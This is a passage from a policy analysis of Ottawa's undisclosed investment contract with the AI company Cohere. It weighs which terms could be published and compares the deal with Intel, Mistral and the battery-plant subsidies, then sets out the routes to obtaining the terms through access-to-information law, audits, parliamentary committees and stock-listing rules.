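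Disclosing penalties needs more care. If, for example, Cohere stood to lose a $300 million instalment for not committing $1.7 billion to computing by the deadline, a data-centre operator negotiating with it in late 2029 could raise its price, knowing that the company was desperate to sign. The effect would be smaller than $300 million, since Cohere would keep the shares it had planned to sell if it lost the instalment, but it could still be substantial. The operator already knows the deadline from the government's release, so only the size of the penalty is secret. Ottawa could say that a penalty exists, and whether it consists of cash, shares or a withheld payment, without giving the amount.

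If the contract sets a minimum sale price, publishing it would be even more damaging. If Ottawa could block any sale of Cohere below $20 billion, for example, a buyer willing to pay $25 billion would have good reason to open just above $20 billion. Every $1 billion off the final price would cost taxpayers about $45 million on a 4.5% stake, so secrecy would protect the public as well as the company. Cohere would probably have to show a serious buyer the contract eventually, but the buyer might already have made its first offer by then.

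The definition of "headquarters", by contrast, would be of no use to rivals, who gain nothing from knowing where Cohere's chief executive must work. Cohere would lose only the freedom to interpret its promise loosely, which is a reason to publish the definition.

### Whether publication would spoil later deals

The other two reasons are about companies that Ottawa has not yet invested in. These reasons matter more because Champagne and Solomon both expect the government to buy more stakes.

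A company's lawyers probably know more about the usual terms than this argument assumes. The same few firms advise on many of Canada's large financing rounds, and industry associations publish model contracts with standard clauses on boards, vetoes and liquidation preferences. But outsiders don't know the mix of terms and the numbers that Ottawa accepted. Secrecy helps the government if it gave Cohere unusually generous terms that it does not want to repeat. If it obtained strong terms, publishing them could help, because the government could tell the next founder that everyone accepts a penalty for leaving Canada.

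Ottawa has invested on published terms before. In 2020 it set up an emergency lender for large companies, later a CDEV subsidiary, and published the standard terms in advance. Interest on the main, unsecured part of each loan started at 5% and rose to 8% after a year. Borrowers also had to give the government either warrants (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price) worth 15% of the loan or the equivalent in cash. The terms applied to both private and publicly traded companies.

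Few companies borrowed, more likely because the loans were expensive and came with limits on dividends and executive pay than because the terms were published. Standard terms for a loan program are also easier to publish than the terms of a negotiated investment, where one company may need a very different deal from the next.

The argument that good companies would refuse public money is difficult to test, because companies rarely announce investments they turn down. Cohere did accept a public list of commitments, including a minimum number of jobs. It might have refused to publish more, or it might have asked for confidentiality because investors always do and dropped the request if Ottawa had insisted. The government could help settle this by saying which side asked for secrecy and whether Cohere has since objected to releasing any particular term.

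### What Intel had to publish

The American government's purchase of about 10% of Intel shows what much fuller disclosure looks like. Intel announced the agreement on 22 August 2025 and described it in a filing with the US securities regulator three days later. The main terms were:

- *Price and size:* 433.3 million new shares at US$20.47 each, or about US$8.9 billion in total, for a stake of 9.9%.
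- *Source of the money:* US$5.7 billion in semiconductor grants that Washington had awarded but not yet paid, and US$3.2 billion from a program to make secure chips for the military.
- *Control:* no board seat and no special rights to information. The government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.
- *Warrants:* a five-year right to buy another 5% of Intel at US$20 a share, which the government can use only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its contract chip-making business.

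People could assess the deal almost immediately. Intel's shares closed at US$24.80 on the day of the announcement, so the government was paying about 17% below the market price and had a paper gain of roughly US$1.9 billion. Existing shareholders could see that they were bearing the cost. Intel also warned in the filing that having the U.S. government as a large shareholder might hurt its foreign sales, which made up 76% of its revenue.

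The warrant is the most relevant term for Cohere because it compensates Washington if Intel gives up control of a business the government wants it to keep. The threat grows with Intel's share price. The government would gain US$4.80 per warrant share at a price of US$24.80 and US$20 at a price of US$40, mostly at the expense of other shareholders. A potential buyer of the chip-making business can include that cost in an offer.

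Ottawa may have obtained something similar to protect Cohere's Canadian headquarters. If so, the Intel case suggests the government could describe the trigger in two or three sentences without revealing product plans.

But Intel had to disclose its deal with Washington because it is publicly traded. American securities rules require listed companies to report major agreements within four business days, so that everyone trading their shares has the same information. Cohere is a private company and has no comparable duty, so a defender of the Canadian deal can fairly say that Ottawa is following normal practice for private companies.

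That answers the charge that Ottawa broke a disclosure rule, but it doesn't show that disclosure would do harm. Intel's competitors can read its terms too, and Intel faces at least as much competition as Cohere. There is also limited evidence that publication doesn't deter companies. Within about six weeks of the Intel agreement, two miners based in Vancouver, Lithium Americas and Trilogy Metals, had announced deals that gave the American government stakes or warrants. Both published the main terms, but as listed companies they could not have taken the money and kept the deals secret.

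### Teck and Mistral

In July 2026, Ottawa announced a planned $400 million stake in Teck Resources to support the production of strategic metals. As with Cohere, the headline figure was a dollar amount. But Teck's shares trade publicly, so anyone can compare that amount with the company's market value to estimate the percentage it would buy, and investors will be able to see whether Ottawa pays more or less than the market price. The government can therefore disclose fairly little about Teck and still leave taxpayers better informed than they are about Cohere.

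Mistral, a French AI developer, is a closer match because it is private and also sells itself as an alternative to American suppliers. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion at a post-money valuation of €11.7 billion. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, took part, but Mistral's announcement did not say how much Bpifrance invested or what stake it received. Bpifrance's role was therefore even less public than Ottawa's in the Series E, where the government at least published its maximum investment.

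The lead investor in the same round disclosed much more. ASML, a publicly traded Dutch maker of chip-making machines, announced that it had invested €1.3 billion for about 11% of Mistral and would get a seat on the company's strategic committee, which is advisory. Anyone could check that these figures matched Mistral's €11.7 billion valuation.

ASML's announcement shows that an investor in a private AI company can publish the price, its percentage stake and its formal influence on the same day. Microsoft did something similar in October 2025, when it said it held roughly 27% of OpenAI. Neither company published its whole contract, but both answered, at least in outline, the first two questions Leslyn Lewis asked about Cohere, which were how much the investor owns and what say it gets. ASML and Bpifrance both invested in Mistral, so harm to Mistral does little to explain why they differed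 in what they disclosed, but ASML has public shareholders who expect to know what it does with their money.

### Ways to publish part of the contract

Ottawa could publish a short summary of the terms, as ASML did, rather than release the whole contract or nothing. This is the quickest option and the easiest to read, but the government would choose what to include and would be tempted to mention the veto and leave out its exceptions. An outside lawyer or auditor who had read the contract could confirm that the summary was complete and fair.

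With redaction, the government would release the contract itself and black out the sensitive parts. Readers could then see the exact wording of the promises on jobs and headquarters, and how much of the contract was missing. But officials who worry about a complaint from Cohere can black out whole pages, when often they need to remove only a date or an amount.

Ottawa could also delay releasing the most sensitive terms, because most commercial secrets lose value over time. A product milestone for 2028 is of little use to a rival in 2029. The table suggests when the government could release each term, if the contract contains it, without doing much damage.

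| Term | Main risk of publishing it today | Reasonable time to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage owned | Very little, since the valuation is public | Now, with an update after each payment |
| Class of share | May reveal other investors' protections | Now |
| Board seat and vetoes | Little, and may deter unwanted buyers | Now |
| Meaning of "headquarters" | Almost none | Now |
| Type of penalty | Little | Now |
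| Size of penalty | Suppliers could raise their prices | After the 2030 deadline |
| Product milestones | Rivals could plan around them | After each deadline |
| Minimum sale price | Buyers could bid just above it | After a sale or stock market listing |

A schedule for disclosing the terms would be better than waiting for Cohere to list its shares. A listing would force the company to publish a great deal, but it may be years away or never happen. Companies that list in the United States must generally identify shareholders who own 5% or more, and Ottawa's estimated 4.5% stake is just below that threshold. Cohere would probably have to file some of its investor agreements, though it could ask to keep the most sensitive parts private.

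The last option is to let a small group of MPs from several parties read the full contract in private. They could look at the milestones and the minimum sale price without revealing them to rivals, then report whether the penalties seem strong enough. This would be a good way to check the terms that Ottawa has the best reasons to withhold. The public would benefit less, because it would have to rely on the MPs' judgment and could hear only a general account of their findings.

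Opposition MPs might also refuse to read the contract under a promise of secrecy, because they would then have to be careful about what they said, even about weaknesses they had already suspected. Chambers and Lewis could learn far more about the deal but be less free to criticise it. They would have more reason to accept if Ottawa first published the terms that carry little commercial risk and kept only the rest for private reading.

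## How the terms could be obtained: access law, audits and Parliament

Despite Solomon's refusal, people outside cabinet have several legal ways to see a government contract. The best known is an access to information request, which costs $5. A request about Cohere will probably fail, because a law that came into force in June 2026 bars CDEV from releasing information about the companies it invests in. Auditors can see much more than the public, but they seldom publish a contract's terms. The House of Commons has the strongest power to obtain them, but can use it only if enough MPs vote to do so.

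### A request to CDEV

The federal *Access to Information Act* (1985) gives people a right to see records that government institutions hold. It covers departments, Crown corporations that the state owns directly, and those corporations' wholly owned subsidiaries. CDEV came under the Act on 1 September 2005, according to its annual report to Parliament on access requests (CDEV, 2025).

Any citizen, permanent resident, or other person or company present in Canada can apply. CDEV's *Transparency you can trust* says the applicant must specify whether the request is for CDEV itself or for one of its seven subsidiaries, one of which is a numbered company. The government has not said which company will hold the Cohere shares, so an applicant who wants to be sure of including the right one might have to pay the $5 fee more than once.

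CDEV then has 30 days to reply. It can extend the deadline if the request covers a great many records or if it needs to consult others, which would almost certainly include Cohere. If it misses the deadline, the law treats the silence as a refusal. In either case, the applicant can complain to the Information Commissioner, Caroline Maynard, an independent officer of Parliament who investigates and can order an institution to release records.

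Maynard described how this works in practice to the House of Commons government operations and estimates committee on 5 February 2026. She receives about 5,000 complaints a year, and her office resolves about 85% of them informally. She had issued orders in 230 of the nearly 3,000 complaints she had concluded since the previous April, mostly where an institution was late. Her power to issue orders is therefore most useful against delay. It is much less useful when an institution replies on time that the law forbids it to release anything, and CDEV can probably now give that reply about Cohere.

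### The secrecy rule for CDEV's investments

Parliament gave CDEV its own statute, the *Canada Development Investment Corporation Act* (2026), in March 2026 as part of the *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026). The statute took effect on 14 June, four and a half months before Carney announced the Cohere deal. Section 21 covers any information that CDEV or a subsidiary obtains about a company in which it holds an investment but which it does not wholly own. This information is "privileged", and CDEV's directors, staff, agents and advisers must not knowingly disclose it.

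The budget act also added section 21 to Schedule II of the Access to Information Act, a list of provisions that restrict disclosure. Under section 24 of the access law, an institution must refuse to release information that those provisions restrict. CDEV does not have to show that disclosure would harm anyone.

A recent judgment about Export Development Canada (EDC), the federal export lender, is relevant to whether this rule protects terms that CDEV negotiated itself or only what Cohere gave it, such as sales forecasts. A nearly identical rule for EDC covers information it has "obtained" about its customers. In July 2019 someone asked for a summary of EDC's support for Canadian companies operating in Honduras. EDC withheld the policy numbers and maximum liability amounts for some insurance policies. The Information Commissioner ordered it to release them, and a judge agreed, reasoning that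 EDC had created these details and so had not obtained them from anyone.

The Federal Court of Appeal overturned that decision in *Export Development Canada v. Information Commissioner of Canada* (2025). It held that an organisation can obtain information through its own efforts. It saw no reason why Parliament would protect a fact that came from a customer but not the same fact when EDC produced it. If courts read CDEV's law in the same way, the secrecy rule covers Ottawa's percentage of Cohere, the price and the share class.

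If CDEV already held the investment when it refused to answer The Logic in November, its staff may have been legally barred from answering.

An applicant could argue in at least two ways that the rule does not apply. Section 21 protects information about companies in which CDEV or its subsidiaries "hold investments", so it might not cover the contract if the finance minister holds the Cohere shares directly, or if Ottawa had bought none when the request arrived. An applicant could also argue that Ottawa was partly paying for jobs and a headquarters, as it would with a subsidy. The appeal court compared EDC to a bank, which owes its customers confidentiality, but said the answer could be different if EDC's job were to hand out government subsidies.

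The second argument looks weaker, because CDEV's statute requires it to act "in a commercial manner" and the government has called the purchase commercial from the start. Calling it commercial helps the government keep the terms private as well as defend the price.

Parliament gave the Business Development Bank of Canada the same protection in 1995 and EDC in 2006, and lawmakers seem to have copied the wording. There is no sign that ministers wrote the newer rule with Cohere in mind. But the earlier rules mostly protect businesses that borrow or buy insurance, while CDEV can now buy shares in private companies on the public's behalf, and the newer rule keeps the price of those shares secret.

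Section 21 allows disclosure with the written consent of whoever the information relates to, so Cohere could remove most of the obstacle by agreeing to let CDEV publish the percentage and the promises, but not the company's product plans. CDEV might also need Schwarz's consent to publish anything about Schwarz. If ministers say that the law prevents CDEV from publishing, the next question is whether anyone has asked Cohere for consent.

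### A request to a department

An applicant may do better by asking the Department of Finance or ISED, which presumably have copies of the contract or at least summaries of it. Section 21 restricts CDEV and the people who work for it but does not mention civil servants in other departments. Government lawyers could argue that the information stays secret no matter who holds it. If they lost that argument, the department would have to rely on the ordinary exemptions in the access law, which are narrower.

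One of these exemptions protects the government's economic interests. It allows a department to withhold information if releasing it could reasonably be expected to interfere with government negotiations or materially harm an institution's finances. This would easily cover a minimum price for selling Cohere, but it is harder to see how it would cover the definition of "headquarters". The exemption is also discretionary, so a minister could choose to release the information.

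The exemption for other companies' business information is stricter, because a department *must* withhold what it covers. It covers Cohere's trade secrets and confidential financial or technical information that Cohere supplied. It also covers any information whose release could reasonably be expected to harm the company's competitive position, cause it a material financial loss or interfere with its negotiations.

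In a 2002 case involving Canada Post, a court ruled that terms the two sides had negotiated were not information "supplied" by a company. The ruling matters for an investment contract because most of its terms are negotiated. Cohere could not keep a clause secret just by calling it confidential, and the department would have to show that releasing it would probably do harm. Cohere's revenue forecasts would stay private, but its promise to hire 1,000 people might be released.

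The law lets a department release some business information in the public interest, but only if that interest concerns health, safety or the environment and clearly outweighs the harm to the company. An interest in what the government did with $1.6 billion does not qualify. This provision applies only to the exemption for business information, so it would not override section 21 even if Cohere's models raised a real safety concern.

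Departments can also withhold advice to ministers and negotiating positions for twenty years, and the law excludes most cabinet documents. These rules would hide the internal debate about whether to invest, which would best answer Chambers, but they do not apply well to a signed contract. A department must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the protected parts, so the best realistic result is a heavily redacted contract.

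Even that could take years. The Honduras request took five years and almost eight months to reach a final ruling in the appeal court, and the applicant lost. A case of the same length that began in November 2026 would end in the summer of 2032, after Cohere's 2030 deadlines for jobs and computing. Cohere could add to the delay by going to court to stop a department from releasing its information.

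The right of access may also narrow. In March 2026 the Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets federal access policy, put forward possible changes to the law. Maynard warned that one of them could exclude "entire swaths of government-held records", according to CFJC Today (2026).

### What CDEV must publish

CDEV must publish some information even if no one requests it. Part X of the Financial Administration Act, the main law on federal money and Crown corporations, requires an annual report within three months of the end of each financial year. The minister must table it in Parliament within 15 sitting days. CDEV's financial year has normally ended on 31 December, so its report for 2026 should reach Parliament in the spring of 2027. CDEV must also publish short financial statements for each of the first three quarters of its financial year.

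These accounts could answer a few of the open questions. CDEV follows international accounting rules, which normally require an owner to record shares in a private company at their estimated current value and explain the method. It should also disclose large sums it has promised but not yet paid. If CDEV holds the Cohere shares, its accounts might show that it had paid $400 million, for example, and still owed $1.2 billion. Later reports would show whether it thought the shares had gained or lost value.

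They would probably not show the vetoes, the penalties or the conditions for each payment. CDEV could also combine Cohere with other investments in a single line, though $1.6 billion is large enough that auditors might object.

Each Crown corporation also prepares a corporate plan that sets out its goals and budget, usually for the next five years. Cabinet approves the full plan, which stays private, and the minister tables a summary. CDEV's next summary should explain the corporation's role in Cohere and how it will judge success. If the summary includes targets for jobs and computing, outsiders can compare them with the October promises.

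The same act lets the minister leave out information that would harm a Crown corporation's commercial interests. CDEV's new statute also overrides Part X where the two conflict, so CDEV could argue that section 21 limits what it may put in these reports. The law therefore requires reporting on CDEV's business, but not any particular detail about Cohere.

### Where the money comes from

MPs may never get a separate vote on the $1.6 billion purchase, because CDEV's statute allows the finance minister to buy new shares in CDEV, or lend it money, directly from the Consolidated Revenue Fund, the government's main account. The minister also decides how much capital CDEV can have, and the statute sets no limit.

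The government has not confirmed that it will pay for Cohere this way, but it is the obvious route. CDEV would receive cash from the finance minister and use it to buy Cohere shares as each instalment fell due. Parliament would have approved the spending in advance when it passed the budget bill in March, seven months before MPs heard about the Cohere deal. That bill created both the open-ended funding and the rule that keeps secret what the money pays for.

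The alternative is an appropriation, in which the government asks Parliament for a specific sum in its spending estimates. Committees could then question ministers before the vote, but no one would be obliged to show them the contract.

A budget sets out the government's plans but does not authorise spending. Department of Finance Canada's *Budget 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, a week after the Cohere announcement. Even a detailed budget can include little about a purchase like this, because exchanging cash for shares does not count as ordinary spending. Ottawa has to borrow the money but gets an asset in return, so the purchase does not initially add to the deficit. Federal budgets usually record such transactions in a table of loans and investments that groups many Crown corporations together.

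The government's spring 2026 economic update did not show how the Canada Strong Fund, with a planned $25 billion, would affect federal finances. The Parliamentary Budget Officer (PBO) reviewed the update and called the effect "unclear".

The cost becomes more visible if an investment loses value. If Cohere lost half its value, CDEV would normally record a loss, which would increase the federal deficit. The Public Accounts, the government's audited financial statements, would include the loss, though not necessarily under Cohere's name. The accounts covering money paid before the end of March 2027 are due by the end of that year.

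### What auditors can see and report

The Auditor General is by law the auditor or joint auditor of every parent Crown corporation unless she declines the role. An annual audit checks whether the corporation's accounts are fair. To check the value CDEV gives its Cohere shares, the auditors would need to read the contract, because that value depends on the class of the shares and on any liquidation preference. Their opinion would cover CDEV's accounts as a whole, and they would not publish the contract's clauses.

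A Crown corporation must also undergo a "special examination" at least once every ten years to check whether it manages its money and operations well. This could cover how CDEV chooses investments and checks companies' promises. The Auditor General can separately examine how departments handled the deal, including whether anyone studied what Cohere would have done without federal money. Such an audit usually takes more than a year. MPs can ask for one but cannot require it, because the Auditor General chooses the subjects.

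Section 21 does not seem to prevent the Auditor General from seeing the terms. The Auditor General Act gives her free access to the information she needs unless another law specifically refers to that power and limits it, and CDEV's statute does not. She can therefore tell Parliament whether the government tracked Cohere's promises well, even if she leaves out the amount of a penalty.

The Parliamentary Budget Officer (PBO), who estimates what government policies cost, is in a worse position. Any parliamentary committee on finances can ask the PBO for a study, and the PBO has a legal right to information from departments and Crown corporations. But that right excludes anything restricted by a provision listed in Schedule II, so adding section 21 to the list seems to have closed CDEV's files on Cohere to the PBO as well as to the public. The PBO could still publish an estimate based on public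 figures or on information the finance department agreed to share. A useful estimate would be how much the stake would have to gain in value to cover the cost of borrowing to buy it, under several assumptions about share class.

The rescue of General Motors and Chrysler gives some idea of what audits can achieve. In 2009 the Canadian and Ontario governments provided about $13.7 billion to keep the two carmakers in business, and a CDEV subsidiary held the GM shares. The governments disclosed some basic terms at once: they would receive nearly 12% of the restructured GM and could name one member of its board. Although Ottawa negotiated that rescue in a great hurry, it disclosed more about its stake in GM than it has about its ownership of Cohere.

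Parliament later had trouble learning how the investment turned out. In 2014, five years after the rescue, the Auditor General reported that the government had managed much of the assistance adequately, but that no single document showed Parliament how much the government had provided, recovered and lost. The information was spread across several organisations' reports. Four years later, the Public Accounts recorded a write-off of about $2.6 billion, which CBC News traced to an old loan to Chrysler.

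The lesson for Cohere is mainly about reporting after the purchase. Even if Ottawa published every term, money could pass through the finance department and CDEV while ISED separately tracked the earlier $240 million contribution, and someone would still have to combine the figures. An audit in 2031 could establish whether the government had done so, but it would come too late to improve the contract.

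### An order from a House of Commons committee

A committee of MPs can order the government to hand over documents, and neither the access law nor a confidentiality clause prevents it from doing so. This power comes from parliamentary privilege, the constitutional rights that allow the House of Commons to do its work. In 2010 the Speaker, Peter Milliken, confirmed that the House could demand even national security records, though he urged the parties to agree on a safe way to read them. A committee can therefore ask for terms that no applicant or journalist could get, including the product milestones and the minimum sale price.

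Section 21 contains no exception for Parliament. Osvaldo Nunez, a Bloc Québécois MP, noticed the same gap in 1995 when the House debated the similar rule for the Business Development Bank. According to the Federal Court of Appeal, he wanted the law to say that Parliament could obtain the information for an inquiry. The House's power does not depend on such a provision, but including one would have prevented some disputes.

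The government operations committee is the natural place to start, since it questioned Pichette in November. An opposition MP chairs it under House rules. Any member could move that CDEV and the finance department produce the contract by a certain date, and the committee could adopt the motion in a single meeting. But government members can delay the vote by talking for hours, even without the majority needed to defeat the motion.

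A committee also cannot punish anyone for disobeying. It must report the refusal to the full House, where the Speaker decides whether the matter deserves priority. MPs then debate it and can vote to repeat the order or to find the government or an official in contempt. In June 2021 the House used this power against Iain Stewart, president of the Public Health Agency of Canada, who had withheld documents about two scientists dismissed from a laboratory in Winnipeg. The Speaker reprimanded him in the chamber. The government still did not hand over the documents as ordered, and the order lapsed when an election was called that August.

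A longer fight began in June 2024 over Sustainable Development Technology Canada, the foundation whose conflicts of interest the Auditor General had criticised. The House ordered the government to produce its records, and some arrived with passages blacked out. The Speaker ruled in September that the government had not complied. The debate that followed blocked most other business for the rest of the autumn, until the prime minister ended the parliamentary session in January 2025. An opposition majority can put heavy pressure on a government that withholds documents, but it can't always obtain them.

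Any MP can also take the milder step of submitting a written question, which the government must answer within 45 days. This would be a good way to ask who holds the shares, how much Ottawa has paid, and whether Cohere has refused to let CDEV disclose anything. The answer may be evasive, and the Speaker will not judge its quality.

The Conservatives had asked for the terms and questioned Pichette, but by early December 2026 no committee had publicly ordered production of the contract, and neither the Auditor General nor the PBO had announced a review. Someone may well have filed an access request that does not yet appear in the government's online database, which lists only completed requests.

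### The battery plant contracts

The dispute over subsidies for electric-vehicle batteries is the closest guide to what a committee could expect. In April 2023 the government announced up to $13.2 billion in production subsidies for a Volkswagen plant in St. Thomas, Ontario. A few months later Ottawa and Ontario agreed to provide up to $15 billion for a plant in Windsor owned by Stellantis and LG Energy Solution. As with Cohere, ministers announced the maximum sums and kept the contracts private.

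MPs on the House industry committee could read the Volkswagen contract in private that year but could not share the details with voters. When Conservatives on the government operations committee later tried to get several battery contracts released, Liberal members spoke at length to delay the motion.

The PBO told the public more, giving people a much better basis for judging the deals without requiring anyone to publish a contract. In June 2023 it estimated that the Volkswagen support would cost $16.3 billion, well above the government's headline figure, largely because it counted tax adjustments that ministers had left out. In September it calculated that governments would need about 20 years to recover the production subsidies for the two plants, while ministers had talked about less than five years for Volkswagen. CDEV's secrecy rule did not prevent these studies because the industry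 department managed the subsidies, but a similar study of Cohere would now be harder.

The contracts became more important in October 2025, when Stellantis said it would build the Jeep Compass in Illinois instead of Brampton, Ontario. The government accused the company of breaking its commitments and threatened legal action. Without seeing the clauses on jobs and penalties, outsiders could not tell how strong the government's case was. The government operations committee demanded the Stellantis contracts and received redacted copies. By the end of the year, more than two years after the opposition first asked, the public had not seen a complete version of either company's agreement.

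Cohere's contract could follow the same course. The terms of such contracts seem technical while a company is growing, and the government can usually resist pressure to publish them. If Cohere missed its hiring target or moved research to Germany, many more MPs would want to know the penalty, but it would be too late to press for a better one.

### What a stock market listing would reveal

If Cohere listed its shares on a stock exchange, it would have to make disclosures that don't depend on ministers or parliamentary votes. To sell shares to the public in Canada, a company must publish a prospectus describing its finances, its risks and the rights attached to its shares. The company must also disclose any shares it issued in the previous twelve months and their prices, and file contracts that are important to its business. American rules are broadly similar. In a large US listing, the company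 would have to publish the prospectus at least 15 days before beginning formal meetings with investors.

The prospectus would not necessarily name Ottawa in its table of major shareholders, because the Canadian threshold is generally 10% of the votes, higher than the American one. It would be more likely to disclose a federal veto over a sale or a move of the headquarters, because buyers of the shares would want to know about it however small Ottawa's stake was. The same goes for an unpaid instalment of several hundred million dollars, or a penalty that Cohere might have to pay.

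Cohere could black out a detail only if it was unimportant to investors and would help competitors. But if Ottawa's special rights ended with the listing, the prospectus might describe them only as rights that were about to expire.

If a listed company bought Cohere instead, the buyer's filings would probably give the total price and might set out how each share class would be paid. CDEV's next annual report could then show what taxpayers had received.
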